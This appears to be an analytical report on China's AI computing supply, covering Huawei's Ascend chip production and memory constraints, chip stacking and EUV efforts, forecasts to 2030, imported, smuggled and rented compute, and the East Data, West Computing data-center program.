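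The systems Huawei has shown are smaller than those it announced. The Atlas 950 on display in July 2026 had 1,024 chips. Reports on its successor, the Atlas 960, conflict. Shilov gives the planned 15,488 chips, while SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市 專家潑冷水* (2026) reports that it will link only 4,096 and cites experts who blame shortages of HBM and factory capacity. Linking chips helps Huawei use more of their speed, but it does not increase the limited supply of chips.

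### Stacking logic from 2030

Huawei also plans to stack two layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Two layers of 5-nanometer-class transistors could hold as many transistors per square millimeter as a single layer made with a much more advanced process. Some signals would also travel a shorter distance, because they could go up to the next layer instead of across the die.

Huawei is trying this first in its Kirin phone processors. It reports that partial stacking raised the density of the 2026 Kirin by 54%, from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimeter. It also reports 41% lower power use and a 13% higher clock speed, although the chip cannot achieve both at once. Huawei was already testing the 2027 version in October, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026).

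AI processors are much harder to stack than phone chips. A phone chip gives off perhaps 10 watts and an Ascend gives off several hundred, and heat from the lower layer has to escape through the upper one. Yield is also worse, because both dies in a stack have to work. In Epoch AI's example, two phone dies with a 70% yield make a good pair about half the time, while two dies of 800 square millimeters do so less than 2% of the time. Smaller dies would help, as would testing the dies first and joining only good ones, but the machines most important to Huawei's method join whole wafers rather than individual dies.

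China can still import most of the machines it needs for bonding, and the memory maker YMTC already uses a similar process. This makes LogicFolding one of the more promising ways around the export controls. But the first Ascend with stacked logic, the 990, is not due until 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in 2028, using dies from TSMC's 1.6-nanometer-class process. LogicFolding could therefore make Huawei's chips much better in the 2030s and still leave them behind Nvidia's.

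### A Chinese EUV machine

A Chinese EUV machine would remove the limit on transistor density. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype. According to StratNews Global's *China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ Targets Semiconductors*, which carries the report, the team finished it in early 2025 and it can generate EUV light, but it had not produced working chips. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) reports that former engineers of ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on EUV machines, worked on the prototype under false names and used parts from older ASML equipment.

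China's EUV project is an unusually pure case of state-directed mobilization. It is part of a chip strategy reportedly run by Ding Xuexiang, who heads the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, and Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes. The government wants working chips by 2028, but according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

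In August 2026 the prototype had still produced no chips, according to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The most notable public progress since then is an EUV light source that Langdao Silex, a Shanghai startup, unveiled in October. The company claimed that 90% of the source's parts were Chinese. According to Levi Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, it produces 15 watts, while ASML's production machines use several hundred. With less light, each exposure takes longer, so the factory makes fewer wafers. The company says it needs another three to five years to commercialize the source. A complete machine also needs extremely precise mirrors, which are among the hardest parts to copy.

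Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a commercially viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China's announcements of EUV progress are partly meant to persuade Washington that its export controls are pointless. He says China celebrated a domestic DUV machine a few years ago, but he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

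By July 2026, Chinese manufacturers had begun producing immersion DUV machines, the type SMIC uses for its advanced chips, according to Levi Li's *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (2026). *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that in November the state-backed toolmaker SMEE claimed more than 90% of the key components in its machines for chip factories were Chinese. But James puts planned Chinese production at five DUV machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. The Chinese machines would give China some protection if ASML had to stop selling it DUV equipment, but they would not let SMIC print finer patterns than it does today.

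Even if China makes its first EUV chip in 2028, mass production would still be a long way off, because it requires many reliable machines and a factory process designed around them. EUV is therefore unlikely to increase the number or speed of Ascend chips before 2030, though it could matter a great deal in the 2030s.

### Projections for 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI projects that by 2028 Huawei could make about 1 million H100e a year with Chinese HBM, or about 1% of Nvidia's output. Chinese HBM supports only about 120,000 H100e in 2026, so the projection implies roughly eightfold growth in two years. Huawei's 2026 figure of 880,000 H100e is not directly comparable because it includes chips with foreign or slower memory.

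Epoch's scenario for 2030 is rougher and deliberately optimistic. Epoch assumes that Chinese companies start 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. It also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, with 16 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and 384 gigabytes of memory. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100e a year. HBM supply would be more than five times as large as in the 2028 estimate, and computing power per gigabyte would be three times as high. The threefold increase is a guess, because Huawei has not published the 980's specifications.

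Nvidia's output in 2028, nearly 100 million H100e, would still be about seven times as large. But the absolute amount of computing power also affects when China can reach a given level of AI. In this scenario Huawei would be more than four years behind Nvidia in yearly output, but in 2030 Huawei alone would make between half and four-fifths as much computing power as Nvidia is making in 2026.

Other forecasters agree on the size of the gap more than on the number of chips.

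| Forecast | 2025 | 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 800,000 chips | 1.5 million chips; under 4% of Nvidia's computing power | 2028: about 1%, with Chinese HBM only |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 chips | Under 1 million chips without more foreign HBM; 250,000 to 300,000 with Chinese HBM only | None |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 chips | 1 million chips; under 3% | 2027: 2 million chips; 1% |
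| McGuire, high case | 800,000 chips | 2 million chips; 4% | 2027: 4 million chips; 2% |

We can now check the forecasts for 2025. The market researcher IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei chips shipped in China that year, according to Tencent Technology. That fits SemiAnalysis's forecast and McGuire's high case, which he had described as very aggressive. His median case was too low by half, and the US Commerce Department's estimate of 200,000 chips from all Chinese companies was much further off. McGuire also cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, although Patel and colleagues give a similar range only for 2026. So American officials and analysts have underestimated Huawei before, partly because they underestimated its stockpile of foreign material.

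Huawei's output could rise considerably if CXMT masters HBM sooner than expected, or if finished chips follow its wafers with less delay, since Epoch's timing adjustments alone changed the 2026 figure fourfold. Huawei could also keep making chips without HBM. If it made 750,000 of them in 2028, each as fast as a 960, they would add about 750,000 H100e to Epoch's 1 million. Huawei may be planning this, because the new schedule includes a PR version of the 960, and the PR version of the 950 was the one with slower memory.

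Even large-scale smuggling of HBM would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. Epoch calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers could supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's. Legal imports would be far easier to expand, and Patel and colleagues report that Beijing has asked Washington in trade talks to relax the HBM controls. New methods that use less memory bandwidth would also help Huawei, but they would help Nvidia too.

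Huawei could just as well fall short. CXMT's HBM may have low yields, rival designers may buy more of it than Epoch assumes, or large packages may fail too often. The United States and its allies could also restrict the tools that CXMT needs. These uncertainties could easily double or halve Huawei's output in 2028, but even at the extremes of Epoch's ranges, Nvidia still makes more than 20 times as much.

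### What Huawei's output leaves out

China's total stock of compute includes many chips that Huawei did not make. Huawei made only a fifth of the roughly 4 million AI chips that IDC counted as shipped in China in 2025. Nvidia supplied about 2.2 million. Chinese companies, including Huawei, supplied about 1.65 million, of which some 265,000 came from Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and about 116,000 each from Cambricon and Baidu's affiliate Kunlunxin. The other Chinese designers need the same scarce HBM as Huawei and much of the same factory capacity, so they cannot all grow as fast as their plans suggest.

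Nvidia isn't the whole American supply either, since Google and others design their own AI chips. Chips also accumulate over several years, and those that Chinese companies bought in 2023 are still running. Chinese developers can get more computing power by importing chips or renting them abroad.

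## How much foreign computing power does China still use?

Foreign chips supplied about two-thirds of the compute that Chinese companies could use at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at 2.8 million H100 equivalents, roughly an eighth of the world's AI compute.

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented in data centers abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
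| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk estimated legal imports and Chinese production mostly from company disclosures. For smuggling and rental, it ran simulations that drew each unknown quantity at random from a plausible range and repeated the calculation many thousands of times. The results depend heavily on the ranges chosen. For example, news of an alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China raised the median estimate for smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

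Two checks suggest the total is about right. A second ChinaTalk analyst started from the compute Chinese models need for training and daily use, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second). That is about 1.6 million H100e if officials were counting 16-bit operations, close to the 1.8 million ChinaTalk finds inside China, but half as much if they were counting 8-bit operations.

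Even the figures for legal imports may be uncertain. IDC counted 2.2 million Nvidia chips shipped in China in 2025 alone, which is more than ChinaTalk's count of all the data-center chips Nvidia has legally sold there since 2020. IDC may be including weaker cards or chips that arrived illegally.

### Rental is the least known source

Before the remote-access rule of November 2026, cloud providers did not have to report how much compute they rented to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say. The largest known projects for Chinese companies are in Southeast Asia, including a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. Chinese use of smaller specialist cloud companies is even harder to trace.

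King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that China rents between 670,000 and about 9 million H100e. The lower limit comes from reported deals with Chinese customers. For the upper limit, she started with the 20 million H100e that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon had supplied by the end of 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips left 16 million, removing what the American frontier developers use left 11 million, and further deductions left about 9 million that anyone could rent. She thinks the true figure is probably near the lower limit, since nothing in the reporting suggests rental on the scale of the upper one.

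The delay in sending data to and from China seems a weak reason to doubt that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk doubts it on those grounds. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, but they can all be in the same building in Malaysia while the engineers are in Beijing. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad and the scattering of rented chips over many sites could be bigger obstacles.

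### Training and inference give different rankings

H100e leaves out memory, so it is a better measure of computing power for training than for generating answers. In training, a chip processes large batches of text at once and uses each number it fetches from memory many times, while memory bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can generate answers.

Nvidia's H20 has only 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, but it can read 4 terabytes a second from memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100. If generating each token requires reading 40 gigabytes of parameters, an H20 could read them 100 times a second and an H100 about 84 times. To match one H100's arithmetic speed for training, a company would need nearly seven H20s.

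China bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. Together they have the computing power of only 224,000 H100s, but the memory bandwidth of 1.8 million. Converting the other chips by memory bandwidth too, using their published specifications, completely changes the ranking.

| Source | Arithmetic speed, in H100s | Memory bandwidth, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 million | About 2.1 million |
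| Rented abroad | 1.0 million | About 1 million |
| Chinese chips | 0.9 million | About 0.9 million from Huawei alone |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 million | About 0.5 million |

Legal imports move from third place to first. Rented and smuggled chips hardly move, because most are H100s, H200s or newer Blackwell chips, whose speed and bandwidth have grown at roughly the same rate. China is therefore much better supplied for running models than for training them, and most of that advantage comes from chips already in the country.

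### What 2026 has added

Chinese factories are China's largest known source of new compute in 2026. Huawei is expected to produce chips equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. The other Chinese designers would add the equivalent of about 150,000 if they shipped as many chips as in 2025 and those chips were as fast as the ones ChinaTalk counted.

Smuggling has probably grown too. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) uses public customs statistics to identify at least $11 billion of suspect server trade in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight Blackwell chips, each worth 2.5 H100e, that would be about 550,000 H100e. The true figure could be lower, because the same customs category covers ordinary servers, or higher, because some chips never appear in it. *No Red Flags* also estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China over the years. An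 H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts including its server and cooling, so this would be about a million H100s, or more computing power if many of the chips are Blackwells. That total is consistent with ChinaTalk's figure for the end of 2025 plus half a million H100e for 2026.

Legal imports have added much less. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At $25,000 to $35,000 each, that is 70,000 to 95,000 chips, and an H200 counts as one H100e. These sales made up about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data-center revenue that quarter. Nvidia has since stopped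 shipping these chips to China.

If rental stayed level and no old chips failed, these additions would bring China's total to about 4.5 million H100e by the end of 2026. Given the uncertainty about smuggling and rental, anything from 3 to 7 million is plausible. But China's share of the world's compute is probably falling, since Nvidia alone is making about 23 million H100e this year.

### What large H200 sales would have added

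When the Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would allow H200 sales to China, McGuire estimated that exporting 3 million of the chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own annual production could match until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Divided equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, the chips would have let each company build a data center nearly three times as powerful as the largest then operating.

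McGuire only assumed the figure of three million, but Nvidia and AMD did ask to sell more chips than that to companies with Chinese ties. The US had approved about 880,000 by May 2026. If most of those were H200s, they alone would have equaled Huawei's whole output for the year, but China bought perhaps a tenth of the approved number.

Few of the approved chips arrived, partly because the Chinese government was keeping chips out. The American conditions on testing and volume may also have put off some buyers. American reluctance doesn't explain the low number. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the export-control bureau, pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

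### Beijing's own limits

Beijing began to discourage purchases of Nvidia chips soon after Washington let sales of the H20 resume in the summer of 2025. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product made for China.

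The rules for state-funded data centers are stricter. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told new projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along. Because local governments help fund so many data centers, the rule reserves a large part of the market for Chinese chip designers. Electricity discounts for users of domestic chips also encourage data centers to choose Chinese chips.

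Private companies have a little more freedom to import foreign chips. Beijing issues import licenses for the H200 case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company's American license is understood to cover up to 100,000 chips (King gives a reported cap of 75,000), but Beijing requires most of them to stay outside the mainland. In practice, that means keeping them in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Some of the chips Nvidia sold in the autumn may therefore be idle.

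Beijing refused the H20, and when the United States then offered the H200, which is over six times as fast, Beijing still held most of them back. McGuire thought the H20 refusal was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips, and it may have been. Chinese officials could now be waiting for Blackwell chips or for looser export controls on high-bandwidth memory, but the simpler explanation is that they meant what they said about relying on Chinese suppliers.

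### Is the policy good for China?

Beijing is giving up compute now so that Chinese chipmakers can count on customers later. The best argument for this is that American supply is unreliable. Washington stopped H20 sales for three months in 2025 and restricted overseas rental of compute in November 2026, both at short notice. A company that relies entirely on Nvidia's chips and software can lose its next generation of hardware if Washington changes the rules again.

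Chinese chipmakers also need demanding customers. Huawei's software improves when engineers at ByteDance or DeepSeek use it, find its faults and write code for it. They are unlikely to do that while they can get something better. Factories take years to build, so investors in memory or packaging will want assurance that Nvidia can't take the market back as soon as relations improve.

But Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory and already has more orders than it can fill, so turning away an H200 in 2026 does not produce another Ascend. The Chinese developer who would have used the H200 has fewer chips or rents them abroad. The lost computing power is also large compared with any likely gain. If the policy keeps out 800,000 H100e in 2026, Chinese factories would have to make up for it by the end of 2028 by producing 800,000 H100e more across 2027 and 2028 than they would have without the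 policy. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 1 million H100e in 2028 with Chinese memory, so the policy would have to cause a very large part of the growth in production.

The case for the policy is therefore stronger for the 2030s than for this decade, and stronger on security grounds than as a way to get more computing power. A ban in state-funded data centers already gives Huawei a guaranteed market. Keeping H200s from private developers too adds little to Huawei's sales while the company is short of memory, though it does give those developers a reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips. That is a lot of computing power to give up for adapted software if transformative AI is likely to arrive within a few years. The trade looks more reasonable if transformative AI is decades away, or if Beijing expects Washington to cut off supplies anyway.

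### What each government can change

Washington can't easily take back the chips already in China, although Nvidia won't service the smuggled ones. It could cut off access to rented chips much more easily. These made up 36% of China's compute in ChinaTalk's central estimate, and between a quarter and a half when only the amount of rented compute is varied across its estimated range.

*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US export-control bureau started mapping this rental in August 2026, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 model drew attention to it. Under the rule that followed, existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get a license. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) explains that American companies that ship chips to the five newly restricted countries must file monthly reports. Those reports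 could give Washington some of the figures that King and ChinaTalk had to guess.

The rule should hurt training more than inference because its threshold applies to each data center. A company can run a finished model in many small data centers but can't easily spread a frontier training run across them. SemiAnalysis, the firm behind Nanos and colleagues' work, thinks Chinese developers may train at home and run their models abroad, according to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm also counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks have put loans for related projects on hold.

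The US and Chinese governments can each block legal imports, and both have done so. Chinese production also depends on both governments, since Huawei still uses foreign memory and its suppliers still need foreign tools. If Washington grants few rental licenses and Beijing keeps restricting H200 imports, Chinese developers will have to get almost all their additional training compute in 2027 from domestic factories and smugglers.

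## What do East Data, West Computing and subsidized computing provide?

AI chips need buildings, electricity and network links, and the Chinese state has much more control over these than over the supply of chips. Its main program for providing them is East Data, West Computing (东数西算). Local governments also subsidize computing for some companies and researchers.

### Eight hubs and ten clusters

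The Chinese government launched East Data, West Computing on 17 February 2022. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes it as the country's fourth national transfer project, after those for water, electricity and gas. The program would send data west, to regions with spare land, cool weather and plenty of wind and sun. Officials named eight hubs, the regions where large data centers should go, and ten clusters, the main building sites within them.

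| Hub | Clusters | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Around the capital |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | Around Shanghai, Hangzhou and Suzhou |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan | Around Guangzhou and Shenzhen |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | Around the two biggest western cities |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Remote, southwest |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Remote, northwest |
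| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Remote, northwest |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Remote, north |

The planners wanted operators to fill 60% of their server racks and keep network delays under 20 milliseconds. They also limited power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment, to 1.25 in the east and 1.2 in the west. Cooling and other overheads at a western site may therefore use at most 20% as much electricity as the computing equipment. New data centers in the hubs should get more than 80% of their electricity from green sources. The national average PUE fell from 1.5 in 2021 to 1.42 in June 2025, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025), but was still well above both limits.

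Planners divide computing work by how much delay it can tolerate. In Hunan Provincial Government's *China Steps up Efforts to Build Integrated Nationwide Computing Power Network* (2026), a standards official compares remote surgery to an ambulance that needs an emergency lane, and says model training and film rendering can wait. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), issued with five other agencies, gives the hubs different roles. Under the plan, the four hubs around big cities should build in step with regional development, while the four remote hubs should concentrate on using their facilities better and taking work from the east. The plan also calls for officials to examine new projects more closely wherever operators have filled less than half of the existing racks.

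Distance is a smaller obstacle for AI than this division suggests. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so a data center 1,500 kilometers away adds about 15 milliseconds to a round trip. That delay could ruin a high-frequency trade, but someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer would not notice it.

### Does cheap power decide where data centers belong?

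*“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake* reports that the National Development and Reform Commission justified East Data, West Computing by saying that electricity can account for 70% of a data center's operating costs. But operating costs exclude the building and the chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates the full cost of a 400-megawatt AI site over three years, using Huawei's servers in China and Nvidia's in the United States.

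| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | $2.4 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Hardware | $4.2 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Electricity | $350 million | Just under $600 million |
| Staff | $33 million | $184 million |
| Estimated training performance | About 128,000 petaflops | About 248,000 petaflops |

Electricity is about 5% of the total cost in China but more than 90% of what the operator pays for power and staff. The commission could therefore be right about operating costs and still have planned around the wrong cost.

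The savings from moving west are therefore small. At an average load of 60%, the site would use about 6.3 billion kilowatt-hours over three years. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* gives prices as low as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour for some western solar projects and up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east. Even that extreme difference would save only about 1.5 billion yuan ($220 million), or 3% of the total. A few weeks' delay in getting the expensive chips running could cost as much.

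ChinaTalk's estimate depends on its assumptions, especially the price of Huawei's servers and the three-year life of the hardware. If the chips lasted six years, electricity's share would approach 10%. The commission's reasoning also fits ordinary data centers better, because their servers cost much less per unit of power. Planners first wrote about the program in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and probably had such data centers in mind.

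Moving computing west also adds costs. Hanso reports that a private line carrying one gigabit per second costs about 160,000 yuan a month, and that such lines can account for 75% of the cost of some computing tasks. The lines are long and sometimes indirect. Data from Qingyang goes west to Lanzhou, then southeast to Xi'an, before it reaches the east.

High line costs matter most for jobs that move a lot of data and do little computing with it. Training a language model takes a lot of computing for each byte moved. A text collection of 15 trillion tokens is about 60 terabytes, which the same line could carry in less than six days, and the developer only has to send it once. Frontier training is therefore one of the better candidates for a remote site, if the site has enough good chips and experienced technicians.

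### Has computing moved west?

According to the Hunan Provincial Government, the eight hubs had more than 80% of China's "intelligent computing" capacity, the official term for computing with AI chips, by the end of March 2026. But Irene and Nick argue that China has put only a handful of data centers in the west of the country.

Both claims can be true because three of the hubs surround the richest cities in eastern China, where most of the country's computing would probably have been anyway. A company that builds in Hebei, the province around Beijing, adds to the hubs' share without moving any computing west. Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) counts 36 data centers in Langfang, a Hebei city about an hour's drive from Beijing.

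Irene and Nick cite a 2025 ranking of provinces in which Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu have the most computing, followed by Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. People's Daily's *China advances coordinated development of intelligent computing, advanced storage capacity* (2026) lists Hebei, Jiangsu, Guangdong, Shanghai and Beijing among the leaders in overall capacity. Irene and Nick suggest "Eastern Data, 45 Minutes Outside the City Compute" as a more accurate slogan than "East Data, West Computing".

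A reader of ChinaTalk objected that "west" in Chinese economic policy often means less-developed areas in general, and that the program is meant to match tasks with suitable places rather than move everything. The ministry assigns separate roles to eastern and western hubs, which supports the reader's point. But the commission also promised that data would draw capital, talent and industry westward, and there is much less evidence that this has happened.

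Inner Mongolia is the main exception. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) reports that 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies have set up there and invested more than 200 billion yuan. They pay about 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour for green power, and data reaches Beijing in five milliseconds or less. In August 2026 the energy company Envision opened a data center with a planned capacity of two gigawatts in the Inner Mongolian city of Ulanqab. DeepSeek reportedly plans a site there too, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026).

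The program has provided some real computing capacity, though its most successful remote hub is also the one closest to Beijing. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, which includes Horinger, has 125,000 petaflops of computing, 96% of it for AI, according to 廉 (2026). That would be about 7.5% of the national total at the end of 2025 if officials measured both in the same way.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

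Official capacity figures rarely show which chips a data center has or whether they are running. Epoch AI therefore estimated the computing power of Huawei's campus at Horinger from satellite images. Its analysts looked for finished cooling towers, spinning fans and parked cars, and used the cooling equipment to work out how much power each building could handle. They combined this with company disclosures and assumed that servers fill about 76% of the racks, the reported rate for the surrounding district.

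| Date | What opened | Total H100e | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | Building 4 | 41,000 | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | Building 5 | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| December 2026 (projected) | Building 2 | 104,000 | 216 MW |
| February 2028 (projected) | Building 6 | 141,000 | 351 MW |

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has cost $6.4 billion so far. If its computing equipment ran at full power for three years, with a PUE of 1.2 and Inner Mongolia's electricity price, the electricity would cost about $270 million, or 4% of the total. This supports ChinaTalk's view that power is a minor expense.

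Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centers, has only about 7% of the computing power of the largest American one, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

Even so, Horinger is big enough to train a large model. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s, and Horinger has about 40 times as much computing power. Not all of it is available for one model, since the campus probably serves many of Huawei's customers. Horinger uses Ascend 910B and 910C chips, and DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Ascend chips suggests that software could be a bigger obstacle than the size of the site.

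Building 6 shows how much Huawei relies on plentiful power. Epoch AI expects the building to hold Ascend 950DTs and to add 37,000 H100e using 135 megawatts, or about 3.6 kilowatts per H100e, compared with 2.1 in the other buildings. The comparison somewhat understates the newer chip's value because it doesn't account for its faster memory, but such a building would be hard to justify in a country short of electricity.

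### How full are the data centers?

Reports of idle Chinese data centers were common in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*, which relays a Reuters investigation, describes many sites running at 20–30% of capacity because officials had expected state agencies to buy computing and few did. By June 2026 the official national utilization rate was 71.4%.

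| Date | Place | What the source reports | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About early 2025 | One site in a western city | Under 50% of racks filled; under 30% use of installed servers | Irene and Nick |
| May 2025 | Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters | 34–41% of racks in use | Hanso |
| 2025 | Many data centers | 20–30% load | Tom's Hardware |
| June 2026 | All of China | 71.4% utilization | People's Daily |
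| 2026 | Horinger New Area | About 76% of racks filled | Epoch AI |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. If operators have filled 70% of their racks and the servers in them are busy 30% of the time, they are using only 21% of the site's capacity. People's Daily does not define its 71.4%, so it could describe filled racks, busy servers or something in between. The older figures also come mainly from troubled sites, which journalists had reason to seek out.

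Still, data center use has probably risen a lot, because demand for AI has grown enormously and the government stopped some of the worst projects. Developers and officials scrapped more than 100 data centers in the 18 months before the Reuters report, compared with 11 in 2023. The National Development and Reform Commission now wants proof of buyers before construction and has banned small computing centers funded by local authorities. Zhongwei pays its subsidies only after a builder has found customers and installed their equipment, which gives local officials less incentive to build impressive but empty data centers.

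*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) calls the belief that China's data centers are empty a lazy assumption. It tracks more than 1,000 facilities and puts the country's capacity at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States by the end of 2026. *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* (Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues) counts 32 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Both totals include ordinary data centers for websites and storage, so neither shows how many AI chips China has.

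Data centers can have empty racks even when chips are scarce, because the building may have too little power or cooling for modern AI servers, or the owner may be unable to buy any. Beijing's telecommunications association found that many western centers mainly store data, which led Chinese analysts to call the program "Eastern Data, Western Storage".

### One national network by 2028

In May 2025 the industry ministry published a plan to connect these scattered facilities. It calls for common standards and labels by 2026, and for most publicly available computing to join one national system by 2028, according to CGTN (2025). Customers could then find, compare and rent computing from many providers without learning a new system each time.

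Much of this exists in some form. By June 2026, China had more than 70 high-capacity links between hubs and other important regions, and the government had approved 17 regional nodes for the network. Xinhua reports that the national marketplace has more than 10,000 business users and over 200 providers. The state-backed Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen monitored 1.37 million petaflops of AI computing, about 72% of the national total at the time. Monitoring computing is easier than allocating it, because an operator can report how busy its chips are without letting anyone else assign work to them.

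The network could be very useful for running models. Each user's request is a separate job, so a scheduler can send one to Guizhou and the next to Hebei. Film rendering, small training runs and many scientific calculations can also be spread across sites. Moving this work to underused sites would leave more of the best clusters free for training.

Training a single frontier model across the network is much harder. When several sites train one model, each processes different data and calculates how the parameters should change. The sites must then combine their results before the next step. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, that means sending about two terabytes. Sending that much over a 400-gigabit-per-second link, the speed that planners want between hubs, would take 40 seconds. In a run with 200,000 such exchanges, communication would take about 93 days. A single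 data center can spread each exchange over thousands of short links and finish in about a second.

Operators can bundle many long-distance links, which costs money, and developers can let each site work alone for longer between exchanges, which can make the model learn less from the same amount of computing. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* relays a claim that a Chinese test network spanning 40 cities reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. Introl is an infrastructure vendor, and the percentage means little without the model's size, the number of chips and how often they exchanged results. A small model with rare exchanges could run efficiently on a fairly slow network.

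Different types of chips are also hard to use together. If a developer combines 1,000 H100s with 1,000 chips that are half as fast and gives every chip the same amount of work, the H100s have to wait for the slower chips at each step. The combined cluster is then no faster than the 1,000 H100s alone. Giving the slower chips less work would help, but the developer would still need software that runs reliably on both Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN. Tom's Hardware considers it impossible to merge the two into one seamless cloud and expects that the ministry may let customers choose their hardware. That would work for renting out computing, but a national total of two million H100e would still be spread across many separate clusters.

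The government seems to recognize this. Its new plan for the communications sector calls for single clusters of 10,000 to more than 100,000 AI chips and better links between sites. It also sets a target of increasing AI computing capacity from 2,185 exaflops in June 2026 to 9,800 by 2030 (an exaflop is a thousand petaflops). If officials count 16-bit operations, 9,800 exaflops is about 10 million H100e, less than half of what Nvidia is making in 2026 alone. The target requires growth of about 40% a year, far below the previous year's 177%. Officials may have chosen a number they were sure to beat, or they may expect chips to remain scarce.

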